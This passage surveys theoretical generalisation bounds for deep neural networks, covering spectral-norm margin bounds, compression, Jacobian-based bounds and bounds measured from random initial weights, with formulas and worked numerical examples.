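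Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, showed that the $\sqrt L$ in Theorem 1 is usually unnecessary, without giving up the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Let $R_\ell$ be the product, over the first $\ell$ layers, of the spectral cap divided by the Frobenius cap, with $R_0=1$. Then

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{15\,B\,\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}R_\ell}.$$

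Each $R_\ell$ is at most 1, so the sum is at most $L$ and the bound is never worse than the older one by more than a constant. If the spectral cap is at most half the Frobenius cap in every layer, the sum is less than 2 at any depth.

Sellke's proof peels the layers in blocks instead of all at once. At the end of each block, the spectral norms limit how much flipping one coin can change the remaining quantity, and this limit shrinks with depth relative to the Frobenius norms. A new block begins each time $R_\ell$ has halved, so later blocks add less and less.

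The constant of 15 matters for ordinary networks. With a sum of 2, Sellke's factor is about 21, and the factor in Theorem 1 is smaller than that up to 294 layers. Sellke's bound also keeps its $\sqrt L$ on ultra-thin networks, where the spectral and Frobenius norms of every layer are equal, although the complexity of that class does not depend on depth.

Wide layers are usually far from rank one. A 512-by-512 matrix of random Gaussian entries has a Frobenius norm about 11 times its spectral norm, so Sellke's sum is only about 1.1. But the product $\prod_j M_j$ is then larger than the product of spectral norms by a factor of about 11 per layer.

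Later work has mostly concerned the explicit dependence on depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines a broad family of deep function classes, covering many activation functions, and proves complexity bounds that grow with depth $L$ like $\sqrt L$ in the favourable case and like $L$ otherwise, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) proves a complexity bound with no explicit $L$, whereas earlier analyses of the same setting usually had a factor exponential in $L$. This result applies only to wide networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values, and it is not known whether it extends to much narrower networks.

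## What do margins and training data add to a norm-based bound?

Apart from the norms of the weights, the bound by Golowich and colleagues uses only the largest input norm and the average margin loss at a threshold $\gamma$ from training. Two networks with the same layer norms get the same complexity term, even if one amplifies the training images a thousand times more than the other.

A bound can use the inputs, the trained network's response to them, and the labels. The inputs matter through their lengths and directions. The network's response includes its scores, its activations (the outputs of the hidden units), and how sensitive its scores are to changes inside the network. Most bounds use the labels only through the margin, but a few compare them directly with the similarities between the inputs, which doesn't require a trained network.

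### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues combined margins with spectral norms. Write $W_j$ for the weight matrix of layer $j$ and $V_j$ for a reference matrix of the same shape, which the theorist must choose before seeing the data. Let $\|W\|_{2,1}$ be the sum, over the units of a layer, of the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. For activation functions with slope at most 1, the spectral complexity of the network is

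$$\mathcal C=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{sp}}\Big)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_j-V_j\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{sp}}}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm. The product limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit (the network's Lipschitz constant). The other factor measures how widely the weights are spread over the units. For AlexNet, $V_j=0$ is good enough. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their own input, the natural choice is the identity matrix.

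With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\,\mathcal C\,\ln m}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, $m$ is the largest layer width (or the input dimension, if that is larger), and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. The number of classes does not appear in the bound.

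Dividing by the margin matters because a network's scores have no natural scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predictions. If $V_j=0$, it also multiplies $\mathcal C$ by 10, so $\mathcal C/\gamma$ stays the same.

### Cover, compose, integrate

The proof counts functions, as the argument for finite classes does, but it treats two networks as the same if their outputs on the training inputs nearly agree. A cover at scale $\varepsilon$ is a finite set of output patterns such that every network in the class has outputs within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest cover.

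Bartlett and colleagues begin with a single layer. Suppose that the inputs to the layer, stacked into a matrix, have Frobenius norm at most $b$, and that the layer's weights have $(2,1)$ norm at most $a$. If the layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ units, we can write its outputs as a weighted average of $2dm$ elementary patterns, each of which comes from one weight with one sign. Now draw $k$ of these patterns at random, with probabilities given by the weights. The average of the draws misses the true outputs by about $ab/\sqrt k$, so at least one selection of $k$ patterns does no worse. Taking $k=a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ makes the error at most $\varepsilon$. There are at most $(2dm)^k$ selections, and therefore

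$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

They then compose the covers. For each element of the first layer's cover, they cover the outputs that the second layer can produce from it, and so on up the network. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add. An approximation error made at one layer grows on its way to the output, by at most the spectral norm of each layer above. The layer's inputs are themselves at most as large as the spectral norms of the layers below allow. Each layer's contribution therefore contains the spectral norms of all the others, which is how the full product gets into the bound. Dividing the total error among the layers in the best proportions gives

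$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{n\,B^2\,\mathcal C^2\ln(2m^2)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

What remains is to turn covering numbers into a Rademacher complexity. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool for this, adds up $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ over all scales and divides by $n$. Since $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ here, the integral contributes only a factor of order $\ln n$. For norm caps fixed in advance, the final complexity term is at most

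$$\frac{72\,B\,\mathcal C\,\ln(2m)\ln n}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

and the union bound that frees the caps roughly doubles the constant.

### Where the width goes

The visible $\ln m$ comes from the $2dm$ elementary patterns, whose number grows with the layer's width $m$. Increasing the width from 512 units to 262,144 only doubles $\ln m$.

The bound also depends on width through the $(2,1)$ norm. If Bartlett and colleagues had capped the Frobenius norm of the layer instead, their covering lemma would contain an extra factor of $m$. The $(2,1)$ norm removes this factor from the formula, but it is larger for wide layers. An $m$-by-$m$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm $\sqrt m$ and $(2,1)$ norm $m$. For a 512-by-512 matrix of random Gaussian entries, the $(2,1)$ norm is about 256 times the spectral norm, and the ratio doubles when the width doubles. With $V_j=0$, the bound for a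 network of such layers grows in proportion to its width. The bound avoids this growth only if most of the weight is concentrated in a few units, or if the reference matrices are close to the trained ones.

A PAC-Bayes version of the bound, which Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues derived in 2017, shows the width openly. A PAC-Bayes bound controls the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one, and a margin condition then transfers the guarantee to the trained network itself. As Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, restate it, the complexity term is of order

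$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2\,m\ln(Lm)\prod_j\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2/\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2}{\gamma^2n}},$$

where $B$ is now the largest input length. Since the $(2,1)$ norm is never more than $\sqrt m$ times the Frobenius norm, Bartlett and colleagues could show that this version never improves on theirs, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Margins of trained networks

To test whether spectral complexity increases with the difficulty of a learning problem, Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on several datasets by plain stochastic gradient descent, with step size 0.01 and no regularisation. They compared the distributions of training margins, first raw and then divided by $B\,\mathcal C/\sqrt n$.

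On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked much the same whether the labels were true or random. After normalisation the two distributions separated, with the random-label margins closer to zero. This is because the network that memorised random labels needed a much larger spectral complexity to reach similar raw margins.

Normalised margins also ranked the other datasets sensibly by difficulty. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1 per cent test error, they were much larger than on CIFAR-10. Randomising the MNIST labels made them smaller than on CIFAR-10, and slightly smaller than on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Margins on CIFAR-100, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, were similar to those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100.

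The Lipschitz constant alone kept growing during training, although the generalisation gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth, and the normalised margin distributions stabilised while the weights kept growing. Weight decay did not visibly change these distributions, and it also contributes little to test accuracy.

This is evidence of correlation but not of tightness, because the comparison drops the logarithmic terms and the plot of Lipschitz constants against the generalisation gap rescales the curves to make them meet. The plots use the sum of absolute weights in place of the $(2,1)$ norm, though Bartlett and colleagues report that this made a negligible difference.

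The bound is vacuous on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so $m$ is at least 3,072, and with 50,000 examples the factor $72\ln(2m)\ln(n)/\sqrt n$ is about 30. No network can produce a score larger than the norm of its input times the product of its spectral norms. With $V_j=0$, this makes $B\,\mathcal C/\gamma$ at least about 0.7 for any threshold $\gamma$ that a typical image reaches. The complexity term is therefore above 20 even for a one-layer network, and its minimum grows with depth like $L^{3/2}$. Later measurements found that bounds of this type can increase as training examples are added.

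### Compressing the trained network

The product of spectral norms describes the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Trained networks are far from this worst case on real images. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured this on a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. When they added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, with 10 per cent of that input's length, the relative error shrank rapidly through the layers above.

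They turned this stability into a guarantee by means of compression. Suppose that a classifier $g$ has only $q$ adjustable parameters, each with at most $r$ possible values, and that its scores differ from those of the trained network $f$ by at most $\gamma$ on every training example. Then with high probability

$$\mathrm{err}(g)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right),$$

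where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)$ now counts every margin of $\gamma$ or less as an error. This is the union bound for a finite class with $N=r^q$ members. The compressed classifier may also use a "helper string" at no cost, such as a list of random numbers, as long as it was fixed before anyone saw the training data.

A simple way to compress a layer is to delete the directions in which it stretches its input least. The remaining rank-$k$ matrix takes about $2mk$ numbers to store instead of $m^2$. If one assumes that later layers amplify the resulting error as much as their spectral norms allow, the error must be kept tiny, and the calculation reproduces the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Arora and colleagues improved on this by generating random matrices of $+1$s and $-1$s in advance and storing only the weight matrix's inner product with each one. The error then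 behaves like Gaussian noise, which later layers dampen.

How far a layer can be compressed depends mainly on its cushion $\mu_j$, the largest number for which

$$\mu_j\,\|W_j\|_F\,\|h\|\le\|W_jh\|$$

holds for the layer's input $h$ on every training example. A large cushion means that real activations line up with the directions that the layer amplifies, while noise spreads over all directions. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{j\to}$ applies the same idea to the Jacobians from layer $j$ to the later layers (a Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's values with respect to another's). For a fully connected ReLU network, the compressed network $\tilde f$ satisfies

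$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\max_i\|f(x_i)\|^2}{\gamma^2n}\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{1}{\mu_j^2\,\mu_{j\to}^2}}\right).$$

The constant $c$ is the largest factor by which the ReLUs shrink a layer's vector. The theorem also requires the network to respond nearly linearly to the compression noise.

The bound no longer contains a product of norms, but it still depends on width. By definition, $\mu_{j\to}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{m_j}$, where $m_j$ is the layer's width, so each layer adds at least $m_j$ to the sum. In the VGG-19, $\mu_{j\to}$ equalled this upper limit in every layer except the first.

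The VGG-19 had 100 per cent training accuracy and 92.45 per cent validation accuracy. The best of the earlier norm-based bounds came to about $10^{15}$, far worse than counting parameters. The new bound was many orders of magnitude smaller. The effective parameter counts below come from a version of the theorem for convolutional layers.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Effective as share of actual |
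|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which hold most of the weights, compress to a few per cent of their size, but some early layers do not compress at all. The seven layers total 4.2 million effective parameters, or 84 per training image. Counting layers 4 and 6 at their actual size reduces the total to about 830,000, or 17 per image. These counts also omit the depth, the logarithms and the constants, so the bound is still vacuous despite the large improvement.

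The experiments give more encouraging evidence about which properties matter. Arora and colleagues trained two copies of an AlexNet to 100 per cent training accuracy, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and the other on shuffled labels. The copy trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and a smaller $c$, as the theorem would predict for the network that generalises. In the VGG-19, the training error was almost zero after 120 epochs (passes through the data), but the test error kept falling, and the bound also kept falling, though by less.

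The guarantee covers only the compressed network. Arora and colleagues verified that $f$ and $\tilde f$ give similar scores on the training images, but $f$ could in principle behave differently on new ones. They left this gap to future work, and *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) closed it with a framework that extends the guarantee to the original network.

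### Hidden-layer norms and Jacobians

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, obtained a guarantee for the original network directly. Let $t$ be the largest norm of any hidden layer or input on the training data, and let $\kappa$ be the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between two layers, also on the training data. Suppose that both are at least 1, that the activation function is smooth, and that the network classifies every training example correctly with margin at least $\gamma$. The simplified form of their bound is

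$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\tilde O\left(\frac{\big(\frac{\kappa}{\gamma}+L^3\kappa^2\big)\,t\,\big(1+\sum_j\|W_j\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}+L^2\kappa\big(1+\sum_j\|W_j\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\|W\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in a layer. The product of spectral norms has gone. For 20 layers with spectral norm 2, that product is about a million. If the measured $\kappa$ is 1, the factor $L^3\kappa^2$ is 8,000, which is much smaller but hardly small.

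A bound that uses hidden norms and Jacobians measured on the training set is hard to prove because uniform convergence needs a hypothesis class fixed independently of the data, and "networks with small Jacobians on this sample" is not such a class. Wei and Ma instead use an augmented loss, which equals the ordinary loss wherever the hidden norms and Jacobians stay below chosen thresholds and rises to 1 as any of them approaches twice its threshold. The augmented loss is never lower than the ordinary loss, so a bound on its average over new examples also bounds the true error. The two losses are equal on the training set because the thresholds are set to the largest values on that set. A union bound over possible thresholds allows them to be chosen after training.

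The augmented loss must change slowly with the hidden activations, or its covering number would be as large as before. Wei and Ma therefore include the Jacobians between all pairs of layers. Controlling only the derivative of the output was not enough, because that derivative is a complicated function of every layer. They also need the activation function's slope to change gradually, which rules out the ReLU. Their separate bound for ReLU networks contains the reciprocal of the smallest absolute input to any hidden unit on any training example, and this reciprocal is large in practice.

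The formula does not include the width explicitly, but its norms can grow with the width. In a 512-by-512 layer where every weight is $\pm1/\sqrt{512}$, each unit's weight vector has length 1, but the $(2,1)$ norm is 512 and the $(1,1)$ norm is about 11,600. The full theorem subtracts reference matrices from the weights, as Bartlett and colleagues' does, and Wei and Ma note that the norms need not grow with the width if the difference is sparse.

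Wei and Ma compared the leading terms of their bound and a spectral-norm bound on WideResNets (wide residual networks) of 10, 16, 22 and 28 layers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Their term, the sum over layers of hidden norm times Jacobian norm divided by the smallest margin, was much lower than the product of spectral norms divided by that margin, and it scaled well with depth. The comparison leaves out the $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ norms. The theorem as stated does not cover residual connections, though Wei and Ma say that a slight modification would.

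They also penalised large Jacobians while training a 16-layer WideResNet. With a low learning rate, test error fell from 5.98 to 5.46 per cent, and without data augmentation it fell from 10.44 to 8.25 per cent. In a network with layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations) it fell from 6.20 to 5.57 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of these networks beat the standard recipe's 4.43 per cent. The results suggest that Jacobian size affects generalisation, but they don't test the bound's numerical value.

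### Work since 2025

Recent bounds measure more properties of the trained network, and several no longer try to avoid depending on width. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe the earlier norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". They build on the observation that training deep networks tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. Their proof splits each matrix into a part with its few large singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) and a part with the many small ones. It counts parameters for the first part and uses norms for the second.

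A number $p_j$ between 0 and 2 sets the balance between norms and parameter count in each layer, and one can choose it after training. The product of spectral norms appears in the layer's term with exponent $2p_j/(p_j+2)$. This exponent is 1 at $p_j=2$ and 0 at $p_j=0$, where only a parameter count remains. For layers of rank $k$, the required number of examples at $p_j=0$ is of order $mkL^2$, compared with $m^2L^2$ when counting every weight. A further version uses the same loss augmentation as Wei and Ma to replace the spectral norms of the layers below $j$ with the largest activation that the training data produce there. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) applies related norms of the singular values to the attention and feed-forward matrices of transformers.

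Yi and colleagues revised the PAC-Bayes approach. Earlier proofs add equally strong random noise to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit the noise for all of them. Their version computes the noise from a sensitivity matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs, and allows more noise where it affects the outputs less. Some choices of this matrix recover several older bounds, and others give tighter ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

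The bound in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) depends on the size of the training-loss gradient along the whole path from the initial weights to the final ones. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) instead uses the trained weights, and its constants depend on their spectral norms and on the sizes of the biases (the constants added to each unit's input).

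## Why measure distance from the initial weights?

A bound based on the norm of the weights includes the contribution of the random initial weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found that this contribution makes up most of the norm in wide networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of 13 widths, from 8 to 32,768 hidden units, on CIFAR-10, the SVHN house-number photographs and MNIST, stopping when the training loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs.

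The rows of the matrix $U$ are the incoming weights $u_j$ of the hidden units, and $U_0$, with rows $u_j^0$, is its random starting value. As width increased on CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm $\|U\|_F$ first fell and then rose, while the distance from initialisation, $\|U-U_0\|_F$, fell. A unit's trained weights pointed almost at right angles to its initial weights in small networks, but in almost the same direction in the widest ones.

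The likely reason is that a very wide random layer already contains units that respond usefully to the images, so training can fit the labels while changing each unit only a little. Wider networks also needed fewer epochs to reach the same loss. In the output layer, by contrast, the norm and the distance from initialisation were nearly equal, and both fell with width, so most bounds of this kind subtract the starting values only in the hidden layer.

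### What the random start costs

A bound can measure distance from any reference point that does not depend on the training data. Random initial weights qualify, because the computer draws them without looking at the sample. For linear predictors the reference point has no effect on the bound. If $\|w-w_0\|\le R$ and no input is longer than $B$, then

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[w_0\cdot\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big]+\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|v\|\le R}v\cdot\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big]\le 0+\frac{RB}{\sqrt n}.$$

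The first average is zero because each coin flip averages to zero. Magen and Shamir (2023) note in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that $w_0$ moves the ball of allowed weights but doesn't change its size.

In a two-layer network, the initial weights still add some complexity. Even if the hidden weights never move, the network is a linear predictor on $m$ random features, $\max(0,u_j^0\cdot x)$, and the output weights can combine these features to match the coin flips. Every bound below therefore has a term for the size of the initial features.

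Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, worked out how much subtracting the initial weights can reduce the number of examples a bound requires. They considered networks of fixed depth in which every hidden layer is as wide as the input, so $m=d$. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of order $1/m$, so a whole layer has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt m$. If each layer lies within Frobenius distance $R$ of a reference matrix, their bound requires about $mR^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a gap of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms.

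Suppose $m=1{,}000$, so that a layer has a million weights. If distance is measured from zero, $R^2$ is about 1,000 and $mR^2$ is about a million, no better than counting weights. If training moves each layer by a distance of 3, measuring from the initial weights reduces $mR^2$ to 9,000. Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound also allows distance to be measured from a reference matrix, but it uses the $(2,1)$ norm and guarantees only $m^2R^2$, or 9 million, for this class.

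### Unit capacity and unit impact

Neyshabur and colleagues' bound treats each hidden unit separately. The unit capacity $\beta_j=\|u_j-u_j^0\|$ is the distance that training moved the unit's incoming weights. The unit impact $\alpha_j=\|a_j\|$ is the length of its vector of outgoing weights, which has one entry for each of $k$ classes. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs. For the class of networks whose units respect given caps $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, their Theorem 1 is

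$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell_\gamma\circ F)\le\frac{2\sqrt{2k}+2}{\gamma n}\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j\big(\beta_j\|X\|_F+\|u_j^0X\|\big).$$

Because each unit has its own caps, the best match to a pattern of random signs is the sum of the units' best matches. Each unit's match has one term from its initial weights, $\|u_j^0X\|$, and one from the change in its weights, $\beta_j\|X\|_F$. Earlier proofs worked with whole layers and used only a limit on how much a layer can stretch its input.

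The theorem requires caps fixed before training. Theorem 2 removes this restriction, and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every two-layer ReLU network. If $A$ is the matrix of output weights, then

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt k\,\|A\|_F\big(\|U-U_0\|_F\|X\|_F+\|U_0X\|_F\big)}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac mn}\right).$$

In the experiments, unit capacity and unit impact both shrank faster than $1/\sqrt m$. When the width quadruples, each falls to less than half its value, so each product $\alpha_j\beta_j$ falls to less than a quarter. There are four times as many products, but their sum still falls. The measure therefore decreased with width, up to about 100 million weights, while the other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose steeply.

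The term $\sqrt{m/n}$ appears because the caps are chosen after training. The proof takes a union bound over all possible values of the $2m$ caps. The number of combinations grows exponentially with $m$, so its logarithm grows like $m$. With 50,000 examples and 32,768 units, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.81 before constants. This was small compared with the first term, but at greater widths it would make the bound rise again.

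Neyshabur and colleagues could shrink this term by measuring the weights with a norm that depends mostly on the unit that moved furthest. The new norm equals the Frobenius distance if all units move equally far, but is about 67 times as large if only one of 32,768 units moves.

### Can the sum over units be improved?

For the class with separate caps on each unit, the main term cannot be improved in general. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if the start is zero and $m=d\le n$, there are training inputs for which

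$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\ge\Omega\left(\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j\,\|X\|_F}{n}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This matches the first part of Theorem 1, and it still holds if the hidden layer's spectral norm is at most the largest $\beta_j$.

The result also shows that spectral norms can miss a factor of $\sqrt m$ in the complexity. If the two layers have spectral norms of at most $s_1$ and $s_2$, the complexity can be of order $s_1s_2\sqrt m\,\|X\|_F/n$. A linear network with the same bounds on its norms computes $w\cdot x$ for some $w$ of length at most $s_1s_2$, so its complexity lacks the $\sqrt m$, which comes from the ReLUs. The earlier lower bound by Bartlett and colleagues for the same class of ReLU networks also lacks this factor.

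A bound that avoids $\sqrt{m/n}$ must therefore control the units jointly, with a few numbers instead of $2m$. The natural choice is to cap $\|U-U_0\|_F$ and $\|A\|_F$.

### Descriptions in bits

Daniely and Granot bound the generalisation gap by counting the bits needed to describe a function approximately. A class has approximate description length $N$ if a sender who knows any function in it can transmit a random message, $N$ bits long on average, from which a receiver can build a random function that is correct on average at every training input, with variance at most 1. About $N/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, then guarantee a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, because a class with short descriptions contains few functions that differ noticeably on the sample.

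To describe a linear map with Frobenius norm $M$ on inputs of length 1, the sender transmits about $2M^2$ randomly chosen entries of the matrix. Each entry takes about $2\log_2(2dm(M+1))$ bits, mostly to identify its position. For $M=3$, $d=1{,}024$ and $m=262{,}144$, the exact formula gives 1,178 bits for a matrix with 268 million entries. Doubling the width adds only 38 bits, because width affects only the number of bits needed to identify each entry, which grows logarithmically.

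The 2019 proof expands the activation function as a power series, which rules out the ReLU. Its sequel, *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (Daniely and Granot, 2022), covers two-layer networks with any activation function that has bounded slope and acts on each unit separately. The ReLU is difficult to handle because a noisy message about $u_j\cdot x$ that is correct on average is no longer so after passing through it. For example, if the true value is 0 and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average output is 0.5 instead of 0.

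Their solution is to send a rough version of the unit, and to send increasingly precise corrections with decreasing probability. A correction sent with probability $2^{-i}$ is multiplied by $2^i$, so the average comes out right and the expensive messages are rare. For slope at most 1, the required number of examples is of order

$$\frac{B^2M_a^2\big(R^2+\|U_0\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

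where $M_a$ caps the length of the output weights and $R$ caps $\|U-U_0\|_F$. The width remains only in the logarithmic factors, which this expression omits.

### Smooth activations and joint activations

Magen and Shamir removed even the logarithm of the width, but only for smooth activation functions. If the activation has slope at most 1, passes through zero, and has a slope that itself changes at a rate of at most $\mu$, the number of examples needed is of order

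$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+M_aB\big(\|U_0\|_{\mathrm{sp}}+(1+\mu)R\,(1+\|U_0\|_{\mathrm{sp}}B)\big)\Big)^2,$$

up to logarithms that do not involve width or input dimension. The ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so its $\mu$ is infinite. A smooth curve can imitate the ReLU, but the closer the imitation, the larger $\mu$ becomes and the weaker the guarantee. Magen and Shamir did not know whether smoothness is necessary.

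It matters that the activation acts on each unit separately. Magen and Shamir considered functions $f(Wx)$, where $f$ has slope at most 1 but can combine all the hidden values. They showed that, for any number of points, a wide enough network of this kind can label them in every possible way at a fixed margin, even when $W$ stays within Frobenius distance 1 of a small $W_0$.

In this construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$, the change $W-W_0$ adds the full list of labels to the hidden layer, and the fixed function $f$ looks up the $i$-th label. If $W_0=0$, a size-independent guarantee exists, but it requires a number of examples exponential in $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. A non-zero $W_0$ is therefore harmless for linear predictors and ordinary hidden units, but not for every layer with limited slope.

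### The path norm of the distance

Lei and Xie replaced the Frobenius distance with a path norm. For a network with one output and output weights $a_j$, they define

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|a_j|\,\|u_j-u_j^0\|,$$

which becomes the standard path norm if the initial weights are zero. It is never larger than $\|a\|\,\|U-U_0\|_F$. If every $a_j$ is $1/\sqrt m$ and only one unit moves, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, or 512 for the widest network they trained.

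Subtracting the initial weights also matters for the path norm. If a random network has 1,024 inputs and all its weights have variance $2/m$, its standard path norm is about 51 at any width. Before any training, the corresponding bound on 13,007 inputs of length 1 is about 1.8, while $\kappa$ is zero.

Let $F$ be the class of networks with $\|U-U_0\|_F\le R$ and $\|a\|\le M_a$, let $\kappa_{\max}$ be the largest path norm of the distance in $F$, and let $\varphi$ be any activation function with slope at most 1. Lei and Xie's Theorem 1, written for one output, is

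$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{M_a}n\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(u_j^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\kappa_{\max}\,\frac{(2+\sqrt5)\,\|X\|_F+c_m\,\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}}{n},$$

$$c_m=2\sqrt2\Big(1+\frac1{2\ln(2m)}\Big)\sqrt{\ln\Big(2m\Big\lceil\log_2\frac{2RM_a\sqrt m}{\kappa_{\max}}\Big\rceil\Big)}.$$

The term without $\kappa_{\max}$ is the complexity of a linear predictor on the initial features. The rest comes from the change in each unit's output, $\varphi(u_j\cdot x)-\varphi(u_j^0\cdot x)$. With the standard path norm and a ReLU, the proof divides each unit's weight vector by its length, and homogeneity makes the result independent of that length. This argument fails for changes from non-zero initial weights, because the change in output need not double when the weights move twice as far.

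Lei and Xie therefore sort the units by how far they moved. Units that moved less than a small threshold get a crude estimate, which contributes the $\sqrt5$. The others are grouped into shells: those that moved between one and two thresholds, between two and four, and so on. Distances within a shell differ by at most a factor of 2, so dividing by the distance adds at most that factor, which gives the 2 in $2+\sqrt5$.

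The bound still depends on the width $m$ through the factor $c_m$. When the weights start at zero, all units share the same set of functions, and the proof needs only the best one. Random initial weights give each unit its own set, and taking a union over the $m$ sets adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln m}$. When $\kappa_{\max}$ takes its largest possible value, $RM_a$, $c_m$ is about 7.8 at 64 units and 11.5 at 262,144. $c_m$ also multiplies the spectral norm of the data, which is well below $\|X\|_F$ unless the inputs nearly all point the same way.

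The initial features can also make the bound depend on width. Kaiming initialisation, a standard recipe for ReLU networks, sets the variance of the hidden weights to either $2/m$ or $2/d$, depending on the version. With variance $2/m$, the squared features of a unit-length input sum to about 1, so the initial-feature term is about $M_a/\sqrt n$ at every width, consistent with Lei and Xie's remark that it does not increase with $m$. With variance $2/d$, the sum is about $m/d$, so the term grows like $\sqrt m$.

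Lei and Xie can choose the caps after training with a union bound over only three numbers: the distance, the output norm and the path norm. This adds a small logarithmic term to their bound, instead of the $\sqrt{m/n}$ in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound.

They also proved a lower bound for ReLU networks. If $r_0$ is the length of the shortest initial weight vector of any unit, and $R\ge r_0$, then

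$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\ge\frac{(R-r_0)M_a}{4\sqrt2\,n}\|X\|_F+\frac{M_a}{2\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(u_j^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof puts all the output weight on one unit and lets that unit's weights move. A single ReLU has at least half the complexity of a linear predictor, since $t=\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)$. Unlike Neyshabur and colleagues' result, this lower bound holds for every set of inputs and for non-zero initial weights. Lei and Xie describe the match in their abstract as tight up to a constant, but the upper bound also contains $c_m$, so in general the upper and lower bounds agree only up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound concerns the class with Frobenius caps, where $\kappa_{\max}=RM_a$, so it does not show that the upper bound is tight for networks whose path norm is much smaller.

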